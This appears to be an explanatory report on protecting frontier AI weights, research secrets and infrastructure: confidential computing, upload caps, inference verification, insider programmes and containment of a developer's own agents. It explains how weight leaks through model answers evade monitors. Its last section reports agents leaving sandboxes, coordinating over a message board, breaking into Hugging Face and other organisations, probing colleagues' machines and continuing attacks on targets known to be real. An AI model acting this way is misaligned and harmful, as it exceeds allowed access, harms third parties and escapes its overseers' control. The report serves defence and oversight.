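As a result, a thief who controls the host computer sees only encrypted data. However, a flaw in the approved software could still leak the weights. Attestation would not detect the flaw, because it proves only which program is running, and the flawed program would produce a valid fingerprint.

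Current chips do not fully support these steps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who defeats that processor's protection may therefore defeat the AI chip's as well. Manufacturers of commercial chips also do not promise protection against physical attacks, so the guarantee is weak against a data-centre technician whom a foreign group pays to probe the hardware.

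Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler problem, which they call a composition attack. A chip may check that each small operation it runs is approved, but a compromised host that chooses the order can still combine harmless operations into a harmful sequence. One remedy is for the chip to accept only approved sequences. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and also removes the need to trust the main processor. Another remedy is to bundle many operations into one larger program and verify it as a whole. Developers could do this without waiting for new chips, but it would make the software more complicated.

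Based on the views of more than 20 experts, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among possible AI security projects. It also found three practical barriers: chips from different manufacturers lack a common format for attestation, managing keys across a large fleet is complex, and security staff do not know how to investigate an incident inside a system designed to keep them out. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the servers that handle customer requests. Efforts to protect training are further behind, although training clusters hold the training data as well as the weights.

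Gekker and colleagues also describe a possible successor, the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights, do all the computation on them and offer only a few fixed functions to the outside. It would have no operating system to attack, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its simple design is secure. The full device is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against the strongest states would by itself take 18 months to four years.

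### Limiting how much can leave

Weights have one property that makes them easier to protect than most secrets, which is their size. A spy can photograph a page of source code, but moving a terabyte takes time, and a developer can make it take longer by capping the rate at which data leaves the building. If *S* is the size of the file and *r* is the permitted rate, a thief who uses the whole allowance needs a time of

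*t* = *S* / *r*

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. Stealing the weights would take about 11.6 days if transfers were capped at 1 megabyte per second, and about 116 days if they were capped at 100 kilobytes per second.

The thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first:

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 100 kilobytes per second |
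|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1,000 GB | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| Compressed fourfold, to 2 bits per weight | 250 GB | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight | 144 GB | 1.7 days | 17 days |

The last row comes from an experiment by Brown and colleagues. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, but they usually need the compressed model to work immediately. With one leading method, quality dropped sharply below about 2 bits per weight. A thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits each, then repaired it using about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used for training. The repaired model lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard knowledge test.

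That model was very small. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to 1.52 bits each and repaired with far less text, scored only 48.5% on the same multiple-choice test, where random guessing gets about 25%. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress much further, perhaps a hundredfold or more. Their evidence is mainly that the compressed numbers stay close to the originals, which doesn't show that a frontier model would still work well. A careful developer should still assume at least as much compression as in the last row of the table when it sets a cap.

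A cap gives someone more time to notice a theft, and the model more time to become outdated, but it does not stop a theft that nobody notices. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵗ, where *t* is the number of days the theft takes. If *p* is 2%, a thief who needs 116 days succeeds about 10% of the time, while one who needs 29 days succeeds about 56% of the time. The real chance of detection surely varies from day to day, but the example shows how much a cap depends on good alarms.

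A cap enforced in software fails if an attacker takes control of that software, so Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that physically cannot send data any faster. The cap would then hold even if every other defence had failed. Anything too large to send under the cap, such as a finished model being moved to another site, would have to go on encrypted drives. This would be a serious burden for a company that trains one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange large updates throughout the run. Anthropic describes its own control as network-level restrictions that make a large theft slower and easier to detect, a more modest aim than making it infeasible.

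In 2025, the Ukrainian news outlet Babel relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI protects its weights with a deny-by-default policy, under which nothing can connect to the internet without specific approval. Unlike a cap on how much data can pass through connections, this policy restricts which connections exist. It blocks an intruder from opening a new connection but not from using an approved one. The report, which relied on people inside the company, did not specify how many exceptions OpenAI grants, who approves them or how much data each may carry.

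### Why customers strain the cap

The method only works if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons. That is easily true for a research model that a few hundred employees use, but it may not be true for a popular chatbot.

Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 5,000 words, which is 30 kilobytes at six bytes per word. A cap of 100 kilobytes per second allows 8.64 gigabytes a day, enough for about 288,000 such users. A service with 100 million of them would have to send 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the example. A cap high enough for that traffic would also let a thief who could use all of it take the whole model in eight hours. Pictures, speech and video would require a far higher cap.

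Serving customers from many data centres adds to the difficulty, because the cap on outbound data has to cover their combined total. If ten data centres each have a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, an attacker who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and steal it at 1 megabyte per second.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a way to reduce legitimate outgoing traffic by using a weaker model to predict much of what a stronger one will write. The developer would keep the strong model in an inner data centre and put copies of a weak model, which it could accept losing, both inside and outside. The inner centre would send only the information needed to correct the weak model's predictions, and the outer one would rebuild the full text. The inner centre need not send back customers'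 questions or the long private reasoning that a model may write before it answers.

Redwood Research optimistically guessed that this might reduce each token, a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of a word, to 0.1 bits. The 100 million users in the example would then need about 8.3 gigabytes a day, which just fits under the stricter cap. The proposal gave upload limits only about a 25% chance of cheaply ruling out theft over the network, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

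*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes that the most capable models should only answer short questions from a weaker model, with a strict limit on the number of bits per answer. The weaker model would write the full reply to the customer. This would allow a much tighter cap on outgoing data, since text compresses far better than weights do, but it seems best suited to tasks where a few hints are enough. A customer who wants a long program from the strongest model would probably get a worse one.

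A thief would also find it hard to use the whole allowance, because customers would complain if most of their answers turned into noise. Redwood Research points out that even a cap set several times too high may therefore work in practice. The developer can also regularly reorder the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, so that pieces of the file stolen on different days would not fit together without extra work. If a theft succeeds anyway, a hidden mark in the weights can help to prove where a copy came from, though it does not get the weights back. Brown and colleagues found this the most promising of the three defences they tested, because it needs few resources and is fairly robust.

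Caps do not stop an intruder who leaves the weights in place and runs the model on the developer's own servers without its safeguards. Redwood Research considers this less bad than full theft, but still capable of causing huge problems.

### Checking the answers

If a server has to send out a lot of data, the developer can instead try to make sure that the data is legitimate. A compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies by slightly changing their wording. Inference verification can detect this by repeating some of the server's work on a machine the attacker does not control.

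Developers can check whether a server is smuggling out model weights in a model's answers because the randomness in those answers is repeatable. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce nearly the same text every time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that logs each prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server then checks a random sample of answers to see whether each token is the one the seed should have produced. If a server chooses tokens to smuggle out data, some of them will not match. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it because the verifier already has the full text and can process all the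 tokens at once.

Model outputs are only nearly reproducible. Chips round their results slightly differently depending on the order in which they add numbers, and when two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is selected. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured the effect on four models in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. Honest servers produced a mismatch on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, and between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one, so an alarm triggered by every mismatch would often be false.

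Rinberg and colleagues instead score each token by how plausible it is that rounding differences alone produced it. A thief who wants to avoid detection can then encode stolen data only by choosing among plausible tokens, which conveys very little information. On a model with 30 billion weights, this cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%, slowing a theft by a factor of at least 200. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends about 1 terabyte a day, a theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They tested only models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

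Their system left open how to combine the scores of many tokens into a decision to raise the alarm. This turned out to matter. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, an alarm at the first token rated dangerous, it went off for almost every honest stream of 250 answers. Their alternative keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies the score by

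1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With an honest server, the factor averages at most 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of *q* gives a total chance of false alarm of 1%. This holds only while customers' prompts and the serving software stay similar to those used for the estimate, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement after major changes.

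The new monitor caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed did better, and on one model a leak of about 0.03 bits per token went undetected through all 250 answers. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, or roughly 13 pages of text. Inference verification can therefore make it impractical for most purposes to steal the weights through the model's answers, but a thief who obtained an encrypted copy elsewhere could still extract the key this way. Developers should keep such keys where the serving software cannot reach them, for instance inside the chip, as in confidential computing.

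In an entry dated October 19, 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a working prototype that runs on real customer traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The check could also reveal that someone had swapped the model for a tampered one. While building the prototype, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic so that it can tell if text changes between systems. Anthropic has already used the signatures to find one very rare, harmless fault.

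Anthropic gives no figures for the share of traffic that the prototype checks, how often it raises false alarms or how slow a leak must be to escape detection. The method also depends on strong assumptions, which Rinberg and colleagues set out. The attacker must not control the verifier, alter the logs or predict which answers the verifier will check, and must have no other way to send data out, such as the timing of messages. Checking answers also would not catch a thief who already has a copy of the weights on a laptop.

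## How are staff, contractors and research secrets secured?

Technical safeguards are much less effective against an employee who has permission to see a secret, or someone who can bribe, threaten or fool that employee, than against an outsider. The US government's definition of insider risk covers people who use their authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes this definition to extend it to AI models. The definition therefore includes both an engineer who sells a training method and one who explains it to a friendly stranger at a conference.

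### How secrets leave with people

In their RAND study of research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe several ways foreign intelligence services recruit insiders. Some recruits want money, as the FBI agent Robert Hanssen did, while others act from conviction, as did Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Extortion often starts with a small favour that seems harmless. The recruiter then reveals that the favour was a serious offence and threatens to report the employee unless they keep helping. Services also use long romantic relationships. Targets are easy to find at conferences because the community of frontier AI researchers is small. A patient service can also train its own agent to become a strong job candidate.

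People who leave a company take their knowledge with them, and they may not realise which parts of it are secret. Some also take files. In 2025 the US Department of Justice published an indictment accusing a Chinese national who had worked for a major US technology company of uploading proprietary information before leaving to start a company.

Other leaks are accidental. In elicitation, a trained questioner draws out information through ordinary conversation, for example by making a slightly wrong technical claim that an expert will want to correct. Researchers are easy targets because their profession values open discussion. Leaving a screen in view can also leak information. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers looking for sensitive information just by looking around succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

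Suppliers such as cloud companies, chat services and consultants may handle research secrets, which exposes those secrets to people the developer did not hire. A foreign intelligence service can also set up a fake supplier or propose a fake research collaboration to obtain secrets.

### Why a conversation is harder to guard than a file

A developer can keep model weights on a few servers, but algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. These insights range from ideas that take a few sentences to explain to a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

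Limits on outgoing data are nearly useless for protecting short research secrets. With a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take months, but stealing ten pages describing a training method would take 0.3 seconds.

A research insight can be valuable even if it takes little time to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose central idea could leak through an overheard phone call. They also cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stole two years of unpublished progress would need about an eighth as much computing power to reach the same performance.

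That calculation overstates what most thieves would gain. A stolen training method is of little use without chips, data and engineers, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. Rivals may also discover the same method independently, sometimes within weeks. Outsiders can infer some insights from how a released model behaves, even if the company keeps its research secret.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how insights might leak, through a workshop in May 2025, written exercises and interviews. They identified 44 attack vectors, 38 of which came from RAND's earlier study of weights, and grouped them into that study's nine categories. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets.

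Most of the new attack vectors exist because people can see, hear or remember an insight. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit several of the 44 vectors, including leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means recruiting and manipulating people.

The panel was small, and only one participant listed expertise in AI research, compared with three in human intelligence attacks. The study also has no table of scores for individual vectors, so readers can't check how closely the experts agreed on each one. Still, the experts overwhelmingly agreed that people are a major weak point, which fits the nature of the asset.

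### Five levels of secrecy

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five categories of attacker in its work on securing model weights. The main tool is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. An intruder who takes over one account, or a spy who gets one job, then learns only some of the company's secrets.

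Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that makes training much cheaper. A researcher on the data team needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of training data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop.

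| Level | Main measures it adds | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions, secrecy agreements that cover insights | She reads the full recipe, as any employee who can log in could |
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, managed phones and laptops, security training, exit procedures, whistleblower protection | Her manager asks the head of the training team, who shares a summary |
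| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, screening of new staff, monitoring of unusual behaviour, no personal devices or USB drives for this work | A member of the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, isolated networks, rules on travel and publication, searches at the exit | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked |
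| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, government clearances or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site | She does not know who works on the recipe. An office that cannot see the technical content handles her request, and the answer arrives on a storage device under a two-person rule |

At every level from ISL2 up, the researcher gets what she needs without seeing the recipe. This is an easy case because her question has a short answer. A researcher diagnosing a failed training run may not know in advance which details matter, and a summary could leave out an important one.

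The first two levels mostly require ordinary good security. ISL3 is more restrictive, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it to what defence contractors and other regulated companies already do. The two highest levels would change how a research organisation works. At ISL4, staff could work remotely only from approved fixed locations and would have to disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them. Companies might also plant slightly different false details in each copy of a document, so that they could trace a leak to a particular copy.

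A developer that divides its secrets among teams has to restrict its AI coding assistants in the same way. An assistant that can read the company's entire codebase might suggest code from a project that the user has no permission to see. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could use a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, to extract code and passwords from private projects.

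### OpenAI's tents

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI began to restrict who could know about its research, according to the Financial Times report that Babel relayed. The policy, called "information tenting", greatly reduced the number of people with access to new algorithms. OpenAI told staff developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared offices. The company also moved much of its technology onto isolated systems and put fingerprint locks on some rooms. It sped up these changes after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

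These measures span several of RAND's levels. Asking whether a colleague is in the tent resembles the informal need-to-know rule at ISL2, because it relies on people remembering to ask. Codenames first appear at ISL3, and fingerprint locks and isolated networks at ISL4. Since the levels are cumulative, having a few ISL4 measures would not put the company at ISL4. The tents also have an obvious weakness, because anyone who overhears a person asking whether a colleague is in the tent learns that the project exists and that the person asking works on it.

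### What an insider-threat programme does

A company needs more than computer logs to judge unusual activity by its staff. An engineer who suddenly reads hundreds of files from another project may have changed roles, or may be about to leave for a competitor. The security team can see the activity, human resources knows about the role change or resignation, and lawyers know what the company may examine.

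The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a joint team to address insider threats, with staff from information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. The standard builds on NIST guidance, which notes that workplace conflict and lasting resentment often precede some kinds of insider crime. If the team sees signs that someone poses a risk, it can suspend that person's access while it investigates.

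The company checks new employees' backgrounds before giving them access. During employment, need-to-know rules limit what each person can reach, and software flags changes from each account's usual behaviour. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also make holidays compulsory for people with powerful access, because a substitute may notice something the absent person has been hiding. When someone leaves, the company promptly cuts off their accounts, collects their devices, confirms that they have deleted or returned its data, and reminds them of their continuing duties.

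Treating every employee like a custodian of model weights would be expensive and intrusive, so the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit industry group behind the draft standard, proposes five sensitivity levels for staff. These are based on how much access a job gives to the most sensitive models and to critical infrastructure. The lowest level, SenL-1, covers basic corporate access, and the highest, SenL-5, covers the custodians of the weights.

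| Level | What staff agree to | Checks and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard secrecy agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring | A detailed background form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs | The same form, with closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel and acknowledging two-person approval | Also verified interviews with the employee and with references |
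| SenL-5 | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems |

The background form is a private version of the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. People at SenL-5 could enter the most secure areas without an escort but could not be there alone. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers, would need a SenL-5 escort the whole time.

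The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring raised a concern. If a foreign intelligence service recruited a custodian just after a check, the next one could be over a year away, so monitoring between checks matters more than the five-month difference between the two levels.

### Anthropic's contractors

AI developers pay large numbers of outside workers to rate a model's answers, write examples and try to provoke bad behaviour. They rarely need the weights, but they do need access to models, sometimes before release.

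In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors were misusing this access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the incident, drawing on a risk report that the company published in August. A few contractors at data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work.

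The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or break into the company's core networks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

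Anthropic acted quickly once it knew about the problem, but the tip came from outside, and the company's own monitoring had apparently missed the problem for weeks. An insider-threat programme that depends on tips will catch careless or talkative people more often than trained spies.

The same risk report disclosed a larger gap on the platforms Anthropic used for human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters for blocking biological weapons content did not run on this traffic, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The suppliers did the vetting, and many of them could not have screened out even the less capable people who might want to build such weapons. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could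 probably have got a job at a supplier testing models for dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from contractors' authorised attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the contractors' 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

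That is reassuring about the 62 conversations but less so about the others. Someone who had taken a testing job to get dangerous information would have looked like an authorised tester, and staff apparently left 348 of those conversations unread. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

A developer that vets its own employees at carefully graded levels but leaves the vetting of contractors to their employers applies its weakest checks to its largest group of workers. It could require suppliers to screen contractors to a set standard, check that they do, and give contractors access only to the models and functions they need for a task.

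### The limits of private vetting

Companies cannot investigate their staff the way a government can, or grant them security clearances. To get a US clearance, a person must need classified information for official duties and have a government agency as sponsor, according to a separate RAND report. Most AI research isn't classified, so most AI researchers don't qualify.

Privacy law further limits what a company may do. Thiergart and colleagues single out two states where monitoring may be difficult, citing California's laws on personal data and background checks and Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints. The researchers also have no settled way to screen people from other countries to an equivalent standard. Both gaps are serious because the industry has its headquarters in California and staff from all over the world.

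Thiergart and colleagues say companies may need government help with personnel security, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also includes personnel security in a proposed national programme to protect AI. Until such help arrives, Thiergart and colleagues rely on rules that prevent any one person from acting alone, partly because private checks on staff are weak.

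Developers would still need compartments and monitoring if the government vetted their staff. Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes both held security clearances and spied for years. Government vetting would probably help, though, because it draws on records that a private company cannot see.

### Suspicion by national origin

Fear of Chinese espionage can easily turn into suspicion of Chinese colleagues. Babel reports concern about growing xenophobia in US technology companies, which employ many skilled people of Asian origin. Such suspicion is unfair, and it could also drive away researchers the companies need and make resentful employees easier for a foreign intelligence service to recruit.

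A fairer programme would base its checks on a person's access and behaviour. The SenL system partly does this, since the job determines the level and everyone at a given level has the same duties. But the same duty can burden some people much more than others. Reporting foreign contacts takes little effort for someone whose family all live in Ohio, but a great deal for someone who calls their parents in Shanghai every week. Prejudice can also still affect which contacts investigators consider suspicious.

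At ISL5, RAND's benchmark would limit the most sensitive secrets to people within a single national clearance system, such as cleared US persons, and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. A company that applied this rule widely would lose part of its research team. This is a good reason to reserve the highest level for a small number of secrets and to tell staff in advance which jobs it will affect.

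### What secrecy does to research

Researchers find mistakes and new ideas by talking to people who work on something else. Compartmentalizing research, so that staff know only what their own work requires, reduces that exchange, and one team may repeat an experiment that already failed for another. AI research is especially hard to divide this way because a change to the training data may make sense only to someone who also knows the model's design.

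The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that security is necessary and that strict measures have drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified those drawbacks in a particular company. Most of those from intelligence work thought physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against radio signals were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

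Companies can reduce the cost by protecting fewer secrets. An isolated building might be justified for a method that would make every future model much cheaper to train, but not for a trick that rivals will probably discover within a month. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave this choice to the developer and take no position on which insights it should publish. That is reasonable for a security framework, but it means the developer must weigh its own commercial interest against the public benefit of sharing, for instance when an insight would make other companies' models safer.

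### Whistleblowers and chief executives

Measures meant to catch spies can also catch employees who want to warn the public. ISL4 includes reviews of papers and social media, monitoring of staff communications, and documents marked so that a leak can be traced to its source. Restricting each person to part of the information also means that fewer people know enough to recognise a dangerous project.

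RAND makes whistleblower protection a requirement at ISL2, before most of the secrecy measures begin, so a company could not properly claim ISL4 without it. Employees must have ways to report "security concerns (including insider abuses)" without fear of reprisal, but RAND doesn't specify who should receive the reports or whether they may go outside the company. This is a gap because an employee who thinks management is hiding a model's dangers needs to be able to report to someone who does not answer to management.

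A chief executive or a senior engineer with unusual privileges could also use a powerful model without its safeguards, or have it secretly modified to serve them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers whose AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research restrict insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that they can't get around an internal policy on how staff may use the models. These restrictions would probably combine compartmentalization, technical controls and monitoring.

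This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Such logs could expose an executive's misconduct, but only if the executive can't edit them and someone with the power to act sees the alerts. A chief executive can usually dismiss the head of security, so a control that binds the chief executive would have to give some of that power to the board or an outside body.

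## How do developers protect their systems from their own models?

AI models now do much of the work at AI companies that used to require an employee with a login. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI staff can give internal models access to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

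A model does this work as an agent, using software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. Each command runs under an account, and the computer checks what that account may do, not whether a person or a model wrote the command. An agent that can edit training code or start jobs on a cluster is therefore a privileged user, like an engineer. It can do harm without anything like malice, for example because its training rewarded finishing tasks by any route that worked. Transformer describes harms ranging from subtly distorted experiments to a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

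### Ordinary rules for an unusual user

Many of the rules for human users also work for agents. An agent should have its own identity instead of using an employee's, so that the security team can tell from the logs which of them did what and can block one without blocking the other. It should also have only the access its task requires.

OpenAI describes an internal agent that noticed a machine it needed had disappeared. For no good reason, the agent began exploring other machines under its owner's account and tried to get into machines belonging to other employees. The attempts on other employees' machines failed, and an account limited to the task would probably have blocked the exploration too. OpenAI lists this among the low-severity incidents that a new monitoring system missed.

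Developers run tests and much of training in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's code can reach. They also need logs that the agent can't change. In its training guidelines, OpenAI suggests storage that allows each record to be written only once, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Someone must also be able to stop a job without relying on the job to stop itself.

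Background checks and the threat of dismissal help protect against human insiders, but they have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent. Developers therefore have to rely more on technical rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal software package server that was connected to the internet.

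According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents used the server to leave messages for one another and to access the internet. They were looking for solutions to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they gained full administrator access to a research cluster, which let them reach cloud secrets. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

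OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Escalation: leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| June 26 | Agents used a login that many jobs shared to gain administrator access to the package server | Separate identities and least privilege |
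| June 27 | An alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop | Stopping a suspicious job |
| July 5 to 7 | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and resumed testing | Isolation: agents found another route to the internet within a day |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Monitoring: no alert led OpenAI to the intrusion while it was going on |
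| July 19 | Agents regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left behind | Access control: reading that storage required no login |

On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected its own agents to it. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is easier to build a system that catches a known incident than one that catches a new one. An alert also does little good if staff let the job continue, as they did after the alert on June 27.

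### Speed, numbers and shared logins

The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters. A security team that investigates alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent that access.

The number of agents also matters. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been working independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents could communicate, the one that succeeded could tell the others how.

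Shared logins make this worse. OpenAI had deliberately given many jobs the same login for the package server, and the agents could use it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. When hundreds of jobs share a login, the login alone doesn't identify the agent responsible, and revoking it interrupts every job.

The agents also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Those unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking that each task had a solution would have been a security measure here, as well as good test design.

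### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes three unauthorised intrusions in six of those runs, each affecting a different organisation. The most serious intrusion exposed login credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data.

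These agents could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the environment, had left the connection open. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real. An older one continued even after recognising in its written reasoning that its target was real.

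Before the tests began, the check of the supplier's configuration failed, and monitoring then missed the error. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested its own systems would have caught it. This criticism seems fair, since Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. Once it looked, it identified all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence was already in its transcripts.

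Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls the incidents a failure of operational security but says the company's internal security did not contribute to them. The tests did run on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. However, a developer that gives a supplier an unreleased model with reduced safeguards still has to make sure the supplier can contain it.

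### OpenAI's pauses and its offline web

OpenAI first locked down the weights of the model mainly responsible for the July attack and stopped all work with it. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists stronger sandboxes, fewer standing privileges and wider monitoring among the changes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

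These changes did not prevent another escape. On September 20, a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours because an expected automatic stop did not happen and staff were confused about what to do. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until October 1.

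OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved web pages that agents can browse instead. The agents can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of containment: sandboxes that limit a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut off the whole cluster from the internet.

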